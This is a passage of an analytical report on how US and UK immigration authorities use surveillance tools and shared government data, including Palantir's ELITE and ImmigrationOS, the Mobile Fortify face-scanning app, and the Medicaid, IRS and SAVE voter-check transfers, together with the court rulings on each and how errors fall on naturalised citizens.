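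Some citizens may get into the files merely for watching an immigration operation. An ICE agent in Maine logged photographs and licence plates of people who were doing so, according to YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026). *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records in Maine show how such entries can reach officers who screen travellers at the border. DHS denies keeping a database of protesters. The denial may be literally true, since a general case system can hold records on protesters without being a protester database.

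ImmigrationOS extends this system. ICE ordered it in April 2025 for $30 million, without competitive bidding. According to the contract papers, it is meant to help officers select and arrest people, show in "near real-time" who has left the country voluntarily, and save time and money on deportations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* values the contract at about $60 million after a renewal that September. Feng and Stanley's figure of over $145 million is for the whole case-management deal.

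The records are vague about AI. Feng and Stanley write only that ImmigrationOS is "possibly using AI", and fixed rules could do much of its work without AI. Palantir's chief technology officer has said the system tracks border encounters and applications for asylum and benefits. ICE and Palantir would not disclose how many people the system covers, which agencies supply the data, or what protects people against mistaken identity.

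Palantir says ImmigrationOS does not track information on citizens who are relatives of undocumented immigrants. The underlying case system does record family relationships, so an immigrant's file could well include a citizen spouse's name and address, whether or not ImmigrationOS uses them. Palantir's claim may be true, but no public document allows an outsider to check it.

During President Trump's first term, Palantir refused to work directly with ICE's deportation branch because of the risk to human rights. It now says that the national conversation has shifted and that its job as a contractor is to obey the law, not to oversee the government. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, says he has examined how customers use the products and will keep doing so.

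ICE is meanwhile connecting more of its systems. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reported in October that the agency was building a shared layer for its enforcement data and had already deployed 12 AI applications. That same month, *$100 Million ICE “Intelligence” Program is a Domestic Secret Police Agency* (Stanley, 2026) attacked a plan for over 140 contract analysts who would look for threats and map relationships between people. The plan had only reached the procurement stage at that point.

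### ELITE and the address score

ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement, helps deportation officers decide where to go by showing possible targets on a map. An officer who selects a target sees the person's photograph, date of birth and other details, and a "confidence score" out of 100 for the person's address.

The app's addresses come from several sources. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which first described the app in January 2026 from internal ICE material, found that one was the Department of Health and Human Services (the next section covers how health and tax data reach ICE). The user guide also mentions immigration applications and what is probably a commercial database. In August, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to buy more commercial data for a Palantir platform, though not necessarily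 for this app.

The AI that DHS acknowledges is modest. DHS's inventory entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a language model that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, so officers don't have to do it by hand. DHS has not published the formula for the confidence score.

An ICE officer whom court papers call J.B. explained under oath how his colleagues use the score. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* quotes him comparing the app to Google Maps. He said officers look for places with many people, and if a house has only one pin, with a 10% likelihood that the person lives there, "you're not going to go there".

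This favours crowded buildings, even where the data are poor. In a hypothetical example, a house has one pin with a score of 90, and an apartment complex has 40 pins that each score 30. If the scores are accurate probabilities, officers can expect to find about 12 of the people they are seeking at the complex and at most one at the house. That makes the complex the better target, even though each address there is probably wrong. Officers will also meet far more neighbours there, including some citizens.

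DHS classes ELITE as not high-impact, so the extra safeguards for high-impact AI don't apply. It reasons that the AI only extracts addresses, which officers check before they act. Feng and Stanley think this badly understates what the app does. DHS's reasoning is fair if the entry covers only the language model, but J.B.'s testimony was about the whole app, and choosing which building to raid considerably affects the people inside.

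*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that ELITE was standard on deportation officers' phones by September 2026. ICE had not published a privacy assessment for the app, and some new recruits were using it before passing their background checks.

### Mobile Fortify

Officers on the street can use Mobile Fortify to identify people. An officer points a phone at a person's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP, whose software looks for similar faces in government databases. If it finds none, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the IDENT database. The officer then sees possible matches with names and other details. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*, the app has been in use since May 2025 with matching technology from the Japanese company NEC. ICE did not train or test the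 software.

The databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). That is several times the US population, so the databases must include many foreign visitors and multiple pictures of the same people. *Mobile Fortify*, a guide to the app by the advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026), lists passports, visa applications and fast-track travel programmes among the sources, so Joan's photo is probably in the databases too.

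Unlike the airport rules, the rules for these street scans are the same for Joan and Emre. The inequality comes from whom officers choose to scan and what they do next. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports, citing an internal DHS document, that ICE lets nobody refuse a scan and keeps the pictures for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that match no record. For Joan, that is about 11,000 times as long as CBP may keep her airport photograph.

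By early 2026 ICE had used the app 100,000 times, according to a *Wired* report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That is about 400 scans a day. The figure shows heavy use, but not whether ICE scans immigrants disproportionately, because ICE hasn't said how many different people it scanned or how many were immigrants or citizens.

DHS says the app helps officers identify people faster, and that it doesn't scrape social media or use publicly available data. But eight months after the app came into use, the inventory still listed the testing, impact assessment, operator training and appeal process as in progress. The White House budget office had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply by 3 April 2026. DHS's update, published in July, filled in most of the missing sections. An analyst from the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had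 happened between the deadline and the update.

Some local police also have a version of the app. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported in June on DHS plans to give officers the technology, which could eventually reach more than 1,000 police agencies that help with immigration enforcement. An earlier app for police, Mobile Identify, showed officers no personal details, only whether to contact ICE or let the person go. It is no longer in Google's app store. DHS also wants a single system for searching faces, fingerprints and irises across its agencies, but this was still only a plan in February 2026.

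### An arrest in Woodburn

The most detailed account of ELITE and Mobile Fortify in use comes from a lawsuit about arrests in Woodburn, a farming town in Oregon. On 30 October 2025, ICE officers went to a Woodburn apartment complex that one of them had called "target rich" and read out licence plates at random for a colleague to check. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that they then followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without establishing who was driving.

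One of the people officers arrested was a Mexican-born woman whom the court calls M-J-M-A-. An officer photographed her with the app Mobile Fortify, which returned a "similar person", but he wasn't sure it was her. He tried again, and the app returned a different person. The team recorded that she had entered the country illegally, although she had come on a valid visa, according to The Daily Beast. Officers took her to a detention centre in Washington state, and ICE released her the next day.

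Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ruled in February 2026 that ICE's warrantless arrests in Oregon were probably unlawful. Officers without a warrant must judge whether the person is likely to escape before they can get one, and he found that ICE was skipping this step. An officer testified that his team had orders to aim for eight arrests a day. The government argued that ICE had solved the problem with a new memo instructing officers to make and record this judgment.

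J.B. and his colleagues also testified that ELITE's map shows people with an "immigration nexus", which can mean no more than some past contact with the immigration authorities. Someone who immigrated lawfully and later became a citizen can have one. This is some of the most useful evidence on how surveillance differs by birthplace, because most American rules stop treating immigrants differently once they become citizens, but the map can apparently still include them. A naturalised citizen has necessarily dealt with the immigration authorities, while most native-born people never have. But the testimony doesn't reveal how many citizens are on the map, and the judge noted that an officer had admitted its leads were generally not accurate.

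It is also unclear how much the app mattered in Woodburn. The judge concluded that ICE picked the town because many farm workers live there, and officers could have known that without software.

Kasubhai's order bans arrests made without the required judgment about escape, but it doesn't ban either app. ICE appealed in April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, and the judge certified the case as a class action in June. ICE has also appealed the certification, though Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons* explains that the plaintiffs want that appeal dismissed because ICE never asked permission to bring it. The original case was still active in November 2026, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

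Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over Mobile Fortify and other tactics. Just Futures Law has sued separately for ICE's records on ELITE and ImmigrationOS, which may eventually settle some of the questions the contracts leave open.

How officers treat a match matters as much as how often matches are wrong. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, has said ICE officials told him that a match is a "definitive" finding of someone's status, and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. This is a second-hand account from a political opponent. The officer in Woodburn plainly didn't think his matches were definitive, but he and his colleagues arrested the woman anyway.

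By October 2025, the news organisation ProPublica had counted more than 170 cases of immigration agents detaining US citizens. Most involved people accused of assaulting or obstructing agents, and in about 50 cases agents had doubted the person's citizenship. The count doesn't show how many of these detentions began with a wrong match. The face-scanning app may sometimes shorten a detention. In Chicago, agents detained a young citizen who had no identity document on him, scanned his face and let him go after the app indicated that he was American.

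### Contractors paid to find people

ICE also pays private companies for skip tracing, a service debt collectors have long used to find people. In December 2025 it awarded contracts to 13 companies, worth up to $1.2 billion over two years. ICE gives the companies names, dates of birth, phone numbers and last known addresses. The companies search databases first, and can then send someone to watch a person and take time-stamped photographs of the person's home or workplace. ICE decides whether to make an arrest.

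The companies earn a bonus if they confirm a location within one or two weeks. Sharon Bradford Franklin, a former chair of the federal privacy oversight board, compared this with paying bounty hunters. Her concern is fair if companies can earn the bonus for a fast but wrong answer. ICE has not published how it checks the results or what happens after a mistake, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the bonus encourages errors.

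AI's role is hard to establish. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren't solely on the streets*, which summarises an analysis by the American Immigration Council, reports that contractors use AI to process more cases faster. ICE requires contractors to try all available technology before sending anyone out, but lets them choose their own tools. One contractor may use machine learning to match records while another has employees search the same databases by hand.

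The contracts allow each of the 13 companies to receive up to 50,000 names a month, or 650,000 in total. At that rate, the companies would receive all 1.5 million names mentioned in ICE's documents in about ten weeks. The programme is supposed to last two years, so either the companies will normally receive far fewer names or ICE will send many names more than once. The maximum spending is equal to $800 for each of the 1.5 million people.

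None of these figures covers the citizens who live with the people being traced. A contractor that photographs Emre's front door may well also photograph his wife as she leaves for work.

### Selfies for people awaiting hearings

ICE also uses BI, one of the 13 tracing companies, to monitor people who are not in detention. BI belongs to GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centres, so one corporate group can earn money from tracing, monitoring and detaining the same immigrant.

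ICE uses BI's SmartLINK app to monitor people it has released while their cases continue. At set times, users take a selfie, which software compares with a photograph from when they joined the programme. The app sends the result and the phone's location to BI's staff. If the faces don't match or a user misses a check-in, the staff follow up and can report the user to ICE. The app also carries messages and reminders of court dates. ICE says the app records location only at check-in when installed on a person's own phone, whereas an ankle monitor records it all day.

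The programme had about 183,000 people in mid-2025, most of them on SmartLINK. That June, ICE told staff to fit ankle monitors whenever possible, and many participants may since have moved to this more intrusive monitoring as a result. That autumn, BI won a new contract for up to two years.

American probation services also use SmartLINK, so Joan could have to take the same selfies, but normally only if the police had charged her with a crime or a court had convicted her. ICE can require Emre to take them because of a civil immigration case.

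Supporters of the programme argue that an app is much better than detention. They are clearly right about people ICE would otherwise detain, but the app is extra surveillance for people ICE would have released with only a court date. ICE's figures don't separate the two groups.

Until recently, ICE also used a computer model, the Hurricane Score, to rate people in this position from one to five. A higher score meant a higher predicted risk that the person would disappear. Officers could use it when deciding how closely to supervise someone. ICE introduced it in February 2019 and had retired it by July 2026, FedScoop reports. DHS hasn't explained why. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that it hadn't helped much. The inventory includes no accuracy figures that could confirm or refute her guess.

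### Visa holders' social media

The United States has required most visa applicants to list their social media accounts since 2019. In June 2025 the State Department told foreign students to make their profiles public so that officials could read them, and in December it extended this to skilled workers on H-1B visas. Citizens applying for passports do not have to do this. This part of the surveillance is well documented, but human readers could do all of it without AI.

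The evidence that AI reads immigrants' social media posts is weaker. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported, citing State Department officials, that a programme called "Catch and Revoke" would use AI to search tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts for apparent support for Hamas. A trial in Boston that July produced firmer evidence of an older method, in which analysts worked from a list of names. An ICE official testified that the list had about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. The judge ruled in September that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for their political speech.

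CBP staff can type a name, email address or phone number into Babel X, a commercial tool that finds and translates online posts connected with it. A DHS document that became public in 2023 showed that CBP could use the tool on citizens as well as refugees. CBP's purchase of the tool doesn't prove that it runs searches on every visa holder. A search for Emre's posts would also turn up Joan's replies to them.

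Tang (2026) reports in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that in October 2026 ICE cancelled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for the system that tracks its visa screening, and moved the system to a Palantir platform. The system keeps track of the screening and may have nothing to do with reading social media, so the move doesn't prove that Palantir now screens visa holders' posts.

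### The British tools

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool suggests which cases officials should deal with first and what they should do. Its inputs can include biometric data, ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and the *Guardian* reported on in November 2024. About 41,000 people were facing removal at the time. IPIC resembles what ICE wanted from ImmigrationOS, but with much less emphasis on finding people.

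The Home Office describes IPIC as rules-based, not as AI, and says an official reviews every recommendation. According to the training material, an official can accept a recommendation by clicking a button but must write an explanation to reject one. A busy caseworker will tend to take the easier option, whether the recommendation comes from a neural network or a list of rules. The documents don't record how often officials disagree with the tool.

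IPIC covers people subject to immigration control, so immigrants who have become British citizens should normally fall outside it. They also should not normally have to wear the GPS tags that the Home Office puts on some people on immigration bail, the British term for release while a case continues. Since August 2021, the Home Office has had to tag most noncitizens on bail who face deportation, typically after a criminal conviction. Some others on bail carry a handheld device and scan a fingerprint when it prompts them.

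An ankle tag records much more than SmartLINK does on a person's own phone, because it logs locations round the clock. Home Office policy also allowed officials to use this location data when deciding whether deportation would breach someone's right to private and family life. A man who claimed to see his children every weekend might have to explain why his tag recorded him somewhere else. This is function creep in Koops's sense, because the tag was meant to stop him absconding.

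From June 2022 to December 2023, the Home Office also tried the tags on up to 600 people who had arrived by irregular routes, such as small boats. In March 2024 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive this was or whether a less intrusive method would work. Mandatory tagging of people facing deportation continued.

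Native-born offenders in Britain can have GPS tags too, usually with an end date. An immigration tag has no fixed end date. Officials must review it regularly, but it can stay on for as long as the person is on bail and the deportation case continues.

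## Court records on service data passed to immigration authorities

Some of the addresses on ELITE's map came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which had collected them to run a health insurance programme. The public knows how the addresses reached ICE mainly because states and advocacy groups sued. In court, officials have to explain what data they shared and which law allowed it, and have sometimes had to admit mistakes.

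Lawsuits are a skewed sample of data sharing, however. People sue over programmes that are large, new and legally doubtful, and only if they find out about them. A routine exchange of records that nobody challenges leaves no court file, so these cases can't show how agencies typically share data or how often routine exchanges go wrong.

| | Medicaid | Tax | SAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people gave the data | To get health care | To pay tax | To get a Social Security number or register to vote |
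| Legal basis claimed | A law giving DHS access to federal records on noncitizens' identity and location | An exception to tax secrecy for criminal investigations | A 1996 law requiring DHS to answer questions about citizenship |
| People covered | About 79 million enrolled | 1.28 million names requested, about 47,000 addresses sent | More than 65 million voters |
| Latest known position | Limited by an injunction whose scope was unsettled in September 2026 | Blocked; appeal court upheld the injunction in September 2026 | In use while the government appeals |

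### Medicaid enrolment data

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. States run it and the federal government pays much of the cost, so states send enrolment records to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Immigrants without legal status can't get full Medicaid, but hospitals can bill Medicaid for treating them in an emergency, and some states insure them with state money. Their details can therefore end up in the same federal files as those of citizens. CMS used to say that it only used these data to run its health programmes, and under a 2013 policy, ICE did not use such information to find people.

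Both policies changed in 2025. In June, CMS gave DHS the records of enrollees in several states, including California. In July, the Associated Press reported, CMS agreed to let ICE search for people among all 79 million enrollees and see details such as their home addresses and ethnicity. Most enrollees are native-born citizens.

The government relies on an immigration statute that entitles DHS to ask other federal agencies for information about the identity and location of noncitizens. The states that sued replied that Medicaid law generally allows applicants' information to be used only for running the programme. Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, blocked the data sharing in August 2025 because the agencies had dropped their old policies without properly explaining why. After they adopted new ones, he ruled in December that ICE could have basic details, such as addresses and dates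 of birth, of people who were in the country unlawfully, but that it could not have medical information, or data on citizens and lawful residents, from the states that had sued.

CMS did not keep to that limit. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that July 2026 court filings showed Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which had passed the data on to Palantir. An injunction can stop further transfers, but a past transfer is much harder to undo when a second agency and its contractor both have copies.

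The line between lawful and unlawful residents is also unclear. By September 2026 the judge had told the administration and 22 states to agree on what his injunction covered. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he was unsure how it should apply to people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals. These immigrants came to the country as children, and the government has agreed not to deport them for now but hasn't given them lawful status. Any rule that separates the Medicaid records of lawful and unlawful residents has to classify them as one or the other.

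Officials give two reasons for the sharing. The first is that Medicaid should pay only for people who are entitled to it. That is true, but CMS can check eligibility without giving ICE anyone's address, and an immigrant whose emergency treatment Medicaid lawfully covered has not defrauded the programme by receiving it. The second is that ICE can't deport people it can't find. This explains much better why ICE wants the addresses, and Chhabria accepted that the law allows some sharing for that purpose. The states mainly worry that immigrants will stop seeing doctors, which a later section examines.

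### Tax records

Immigrants who can't get a Social Security number file tax returns under a different number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues. The law that keeps tax returns confidential also covers theirs.

That law has an exception for agencies investigating crimes unrelated to tax. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS signed an agreement to use it. ICE would ask for the addresses of people under criminal investigation, for instance for staying in the country after a final deportation order, which can be a crime. The exception requires the agency to supply the person's name and address with its request, so it is poorly suited to ICE's main purpose, which was to find out where people lived.

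In the summer of 2025, ICE asked the IRS for information on 1.28 million people. The IRS could match only about 47,000 of them, or 4%, and sent ICE their last known addresses in August.

In February 2026 an IRS official admitted to the court that, for fewer than 5% of these people, the agency had sent an address even though ICE's own address for them was missing or incomplete. But Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly determined that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times, according to the Courthouse News report *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful* (2026). She found that the IRS had handed over addresses even where ICE had entered random numbers as the ZIP code, and that roughly 85% or more of the disclosures were illegal.

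These breaches of procedure don't prove that the IRS sent ICE to the wrong homes. But the procedure helps prevent such mistakes, because an old address is one of the few things that can distinguish two taxpayers named José Hernández. Even a correct match gives ICE only the last address the IRS had, and someone else may live there now.

Kollar-Kotelly blocked the policy in November 2025. On 8 September 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously upheld her decision (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the panel found the arrangement probably violates the law. That is the standard for a preliminary injunction, so the ruling was not a final judgment. Earlier in 2026, another panel of the same court had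 declined to block the agreement in a separate case. The two decisions are compatible if the agreement itself was lawful but the IRS ignored its conditions. In February, Judge Talwani in Boston also ordered ICE not to use the addresses it already had.

The government argues that Congress wrote an exception into the tax law for criminal investigations, and that ICE investigates crimes. The groups that sued say ICE wanted the addresses for civil deportations, for which the law has no exception. The size of the request supports them, because it is hard to believe that ICE had 1.28 million criminal investigations under way.

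### SAVE and the voter rolls

In 1986 Congress ordered the creation of the system now called SAVE, so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. States have also used it to check voters since 2005, but they had to enter people one at a time and needed each person's immigration file number, which election offices often don't have. In May 2025 DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload whole lists. States could then also check native-born citizens, most of whom have no immigration file.

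In its *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE system had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in every 2,300. Federal agencies had also submitted more than 298 million requests, many of them to check benefits.

An election official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, and uploads it to SAVE. SAVE compares the entries with the master file of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which includes a code for citizenship. If the code is "A", for citizen, the search ends. If it isn't, and SAVE can find an immigration number for the voter, it searches 16 more federal systems, and an analyst reviews the case if those don't settle it. If SAVE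 can't find an immigration number, the automatic search stops, and the state has to supply one or ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

This is ordinary data linkage and does not require AI. Its main weakness is that the records are old, which a more sophisticated matching program would not fix.

### Why naturalised citizens fail the check

The Social Security Administration (SSA) records people's citizenship when they apply for a Social Security number. Many immigrants apply soon after they arrive because they need the number to work. If they later become citizens, they don't have to tell SSA until they want a replacement card or claim a benefit, which may be decades later if the benefit is a retirement pension. Until then, SSA's records may still show the status they had when they applied.

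Suppose Emre got his Social Security number in his first month on a work visa. SSA would have given him code "B", for a noncitizen who is allowed to work. Ten years later he naturalises and registers to vote, and his code is still "B". If SSA has his immigration number, SAVE can probably find his naturalisation in another database. If not, he gets a letter from the election office. Joan's code has been "A", for a citizen, since her parents applied for her number, and it will stay correct unless she gives up her citizenship.

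The problem should shrink slowly, because since April 2024 immigrants have been able to use their citizenship application form to ask for their Social Security record to be updated. That doesn't correct the files of people who naturalised earlier. It also doesn't help people who become citizens automatically as children when their parents naturalise. They may never apply for their own citizenship certificate, and if they don't, even their immigration file can still describe them as permanent residents.

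Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager through his parents. Joffe-Block (2026), in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*, reports that Texas flagged him after running its voter list through SAVE, then removed him from the rolls when he didn't answer a letter in time. He renewed his passport, showed it to the county and got his registration back. The agency that runs SAVE acknowledges that it can't verify some categories of foreign-born citizens.

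In a hypothetical state with 1,000,000 registered voters, 80,000 are naturalised citizens. If the records of 1% of them are out of date, the system wrongly flags 800 citizens. If the roll also includes 100 noncitizens and the system finds them all, 800 of its 900 flags are wrong.

All 800 of the system's errors in this example fall on naturalised citizens, who have a one in a hundred chance of being falsely flagged, while native-born voters have no chance. An official could still truthfully call the system extremely accurate, because it is right about 99.92% of voters.

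The real figure isn't quite zero. SSA has required proof of citizenship or immigration status only since October 1972, so the files of some older native-born people may have no citizenship code. A typing mistake or a change of surname can also prevent a match. The example leaves these problems out because they aren't caused by old immigration records. It also leaves out the 16 extra databases and the analysts, who should clear many people like Emre before a state sees their names.

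### Measured error rates

The best recent estimate of the share of flagged people who are citizens is 22%, much lower than eight in nine. It comes from an examination of SAVE released in December 2026, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5 are citizens* (2026). If that share held for all 28,635 flags, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens. In the invented state, with 100 real noncitizens on the roll, the same share would mean about 28 wrong flags instead of 800.

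Most of the local evidence comes from Texas. In 2025 the state ran more than 18 million registered voters through SAVE and flagged more than 2,700. Travis County, which includes Austin, found that 25% of those flagged there had already proved their citizenship. Other Texas counties found hundreds of people on the list who had registered through the driving-licence agency. That agency asks for proof of citizenship and keeps copies, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The state had not checked those files before sending the counties the list.

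These figures probably miss some errors. A county can confirm that a voter is a citizen if it finds a passport on file or the voter brings one in. If the voter ignores the letter, the county may never find out. The Fulcrum reports that counties received few replies, and at least one official thought that news of immigration agents arresting citizens might be a reason. It would be a mistake to count all the voters who don't reply as noncitizens, or all of them as citizens.

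Celia Israel, who handles voter registration in Travis County, pointed out that the findings didn't show when people had given the state their documents. Some might have naturalised since then, so the files alone may not prove that SAVE was wrong on a particular date.

Error rates per flag also differ greatly from error rates per voter. Even if all 28,635 flags had been wrong, SAVE would have wrongly flagged fewer than one voter in 2,000. Supporters tend to quote the rate per voter and critics the rate per flag, and both can be correct. The most useful figure for judging whether immigrants bear more of the errors would be the share of naturalised voters whom SAVE wrongly flags. Nobody has published that figure for the whole country, because most states don't record which voters are naturalised.

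### The fight over the new SAVE

The League of Women Voters, an organisation that registers and informs voters, sued with a privacy group in September 2025. They argued that people had given SSA their details to get a Social Security number, and that the law barred the agency from passing those details to DHS and the states without consent. The Justice Department's defence relies mainly on the 1996 law. That law requires DHS to respond when a state asks about someone's citizenship, and provides that other federal laws can't restrict the exchange of this information. The government reads this as overriding the confidentiality rules.

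Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected this reading in June 2026 and struck down the new system. Her opinion, which the Department of Justice attached to its application, cites DHS privacy reviews from July and September 2025. Those reviews recorded that the change was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and that inaccurate Social Security data "could cause incomplete or false results". DHS had launched the system in May 2025 and published the notice the Act requires at the end of October.

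Four naturalised or foreign-born citizens from Texas gave sworn statements that the state had flagged them. Two kept their registrations by producing documents, and Texas cancelled the registrations of the other two. The government replied that Texas was responsible, because SAVE never definitively identifies anyone as a non-citizen and only reports that it can't confirm citizenship. That is a fair description of many responses, but it matters less than the government suggests, because cancelled registrations are a foreseeable result of the process. Under DHS's standard agreement, states are to contact every voter whom SAVE doesn't identify as a citizen and ask for proof, which Texas gives voters 30 days to provide.

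The government and Texas also stressed how few voters have out-of-date records. Sooknanan called this a red herring, since a person can sue over an injury that few others share. She was right about the law, but the number matters for policy, because an election office can phone 50 people before it cancels any registrations but probably can't phone 50,000.

For part of the summer, the system was lawful in only some states. In November 2025, eleven days after Sooknanan wrote that she doubted the changes were legal, DHS settled a case with Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio and promised them bulk searches by Social Security number. A federal court in Florida enforced that promise in July, so DHS restored the features for those four states only. The League of Women Voters argued in its *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) that DHS had created its own difficulty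 by settling.

The D.C. Circuit (2026) voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's order during the appeal. The Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September, with its three liberal justices dissenting. The majority reasoned that the order prevented checks on individual voters, which federal law allows even in the last 90 days before an election, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Justice Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens. Election experts expected the ruling to have little immediate effect on the November midterms, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

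The suspension lasts until the appeal and any further petition to the Supreme Court are over, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). States can therefore use the new SAVE in December 2026, although no appeals court has issued a final ruling that it is legal.

The government's practical case for SAVE is stronger than its case for the other two transfers. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, and states have a legal duty to keep their rolls accurate. The old system was slow and couldn't confirm the citizenship of most native-born voters. With the new one, a state can set aside more than 99.9% of its list and look closely at the rest. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, describes a December report that found the tool unreliable but valuable as a first screen.

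SAVE could be reasonable as a first screen if a state then searched its own licence files, tried to reach the voter more than once and cancelled a registration only if it had positive evidence that the person was not a citizen. But a letter with a 30-day deadline makes the first screen nearly a final decision, and the burden of answering it falls mostly on immigrants who are citizens. The League's privacy objection would remain even if SAVE made no mistakes, because it concerns the use of 65 million people's records for a purpose they were never told about.

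### Data on three in four adults

Besides federal data from Medicaid, the IRS and SSA, ICE gets data from states and private companies. In *American Dragnet*, Wang, McDonald and colleagues (2022) at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology tried to measure how much. They spent two years filing hundreds of public records requests and going through ICE's spending records. Their evidence comes from outside the courts, but it covers the same kind of transfer, in which people give data to get a service and an immigration agency later uses that data.

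| Type of data | Wang and colleagues' estimate of ICE's reach |
|---|---|
| Driving licence records | 74% of American adults |
| New gas, electricity, phone or internet connections | 74% of adults, if they moved home and signed up |
| Number-plate cameras | Cities and towns where 70% of adults live |
| Driving licence photographs searched with face recognition | 32% of adults |

Most of these figures measure access rather than use. ICE could look up the licence records of three in four adults, but that doesn't mean it did. The camera estimate is looser still, because someone can live in a city with cameras without their car having been recorded. Some of the findings are also dated. In 2021 the industry body behind much of the utility data agreed to stop selling it for such uses, and several states have restricted access to licence and number-plate data, with results that a later section describes.

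Even so, ICE's data must include native-born people as well as immigrants. Immigrants are fewer than one in five American adults. Even if all of them were in the licence records that ICE can reach, more than 70% of the people in those records would be native-born. By this measure, Joan and Emre are under the same surveillance. When Joan signs up for electricity in a new flat, the same companies can pass her address to the same databases as his.

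But an ICE officer has no reason to look Joan up unless she is suspected of a crime or lives with someone ICE wants to deport. The electricity company collected the same data from her and Emre, and collecting only his would have been no cheaper or easier. The company probably doesn't know which of its customers were born abroad.

The gap between immigrants and the native-born therefore lies in how officers use the data, as with ICE's face scans in the street, and counting whose data an agency holds is a poor way to measure it. SAVE has a similar pattern, except that it checks native-born and naturalised voters in the same way and on the same day, and most of its known errors fall on people who have the same right to vote as everyone else.

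## Statistical audits of benefit-fraud algorithms

Auditors have compared how a few European welfare systems treat different groups, a kind of comparison that is missing for SAVE. These systems rank benefit claimants by how likely they are to have made a mistake or cheated, and officials investigate those ranked highest. Because officials record what they find, an auditor with access to the records can compare how often the system flags each group and how often it does so wrongly.

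Statistical audits give the most direct comparisons of immigrants and the native-born, although most compare people by family origin and one by citizenship. The audited systems also aren't representative of welfare algorithms, because journalists tended to examine systems they already suspected and could test only those for which someone had released data.

### Selection rates, false positives and precision

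The selection rate is the share of a group that a system flags. If it flags 20% of immigrants who claim a benefit and 10% of native-born claimants, it selects immigrants twice as often. This difference doesn't prove that the system is unfair, because immigrants may make more mistakes, for instance if they have to fill in the form in their third language.

The false positive rate is the share of blameless people in a group whom the system flags. If Emre has filled in his form correctly, this is the chance that officials will investigate him anyway. Precision is the share of flagged people who really did make a mistake, so it tells an agency how many of its investigations are worthwhile. (If 22% of the people SAVE flags are citizens, its precision is 78%.)

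A system can be exactly as precise for one group as for another and still wrongly flag one of them far more often. An identity connects the two measures:

**FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)**

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the share of the group who have made a mistake. PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who have made a mistake whom the system misses, so 1−FNR is the share it catches.

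The formula can be derived by counting people. Multiplying p by 1−FNR gives the share of the group that the system flags correctly. For each person it flags correctly, the system flags (1−PPV)/PPV people wrongly, so multiplying by that ratio gives the share of the group it flags wrongly. Dividing by 1−p, the innocent share of the group, gives the false positive rate.

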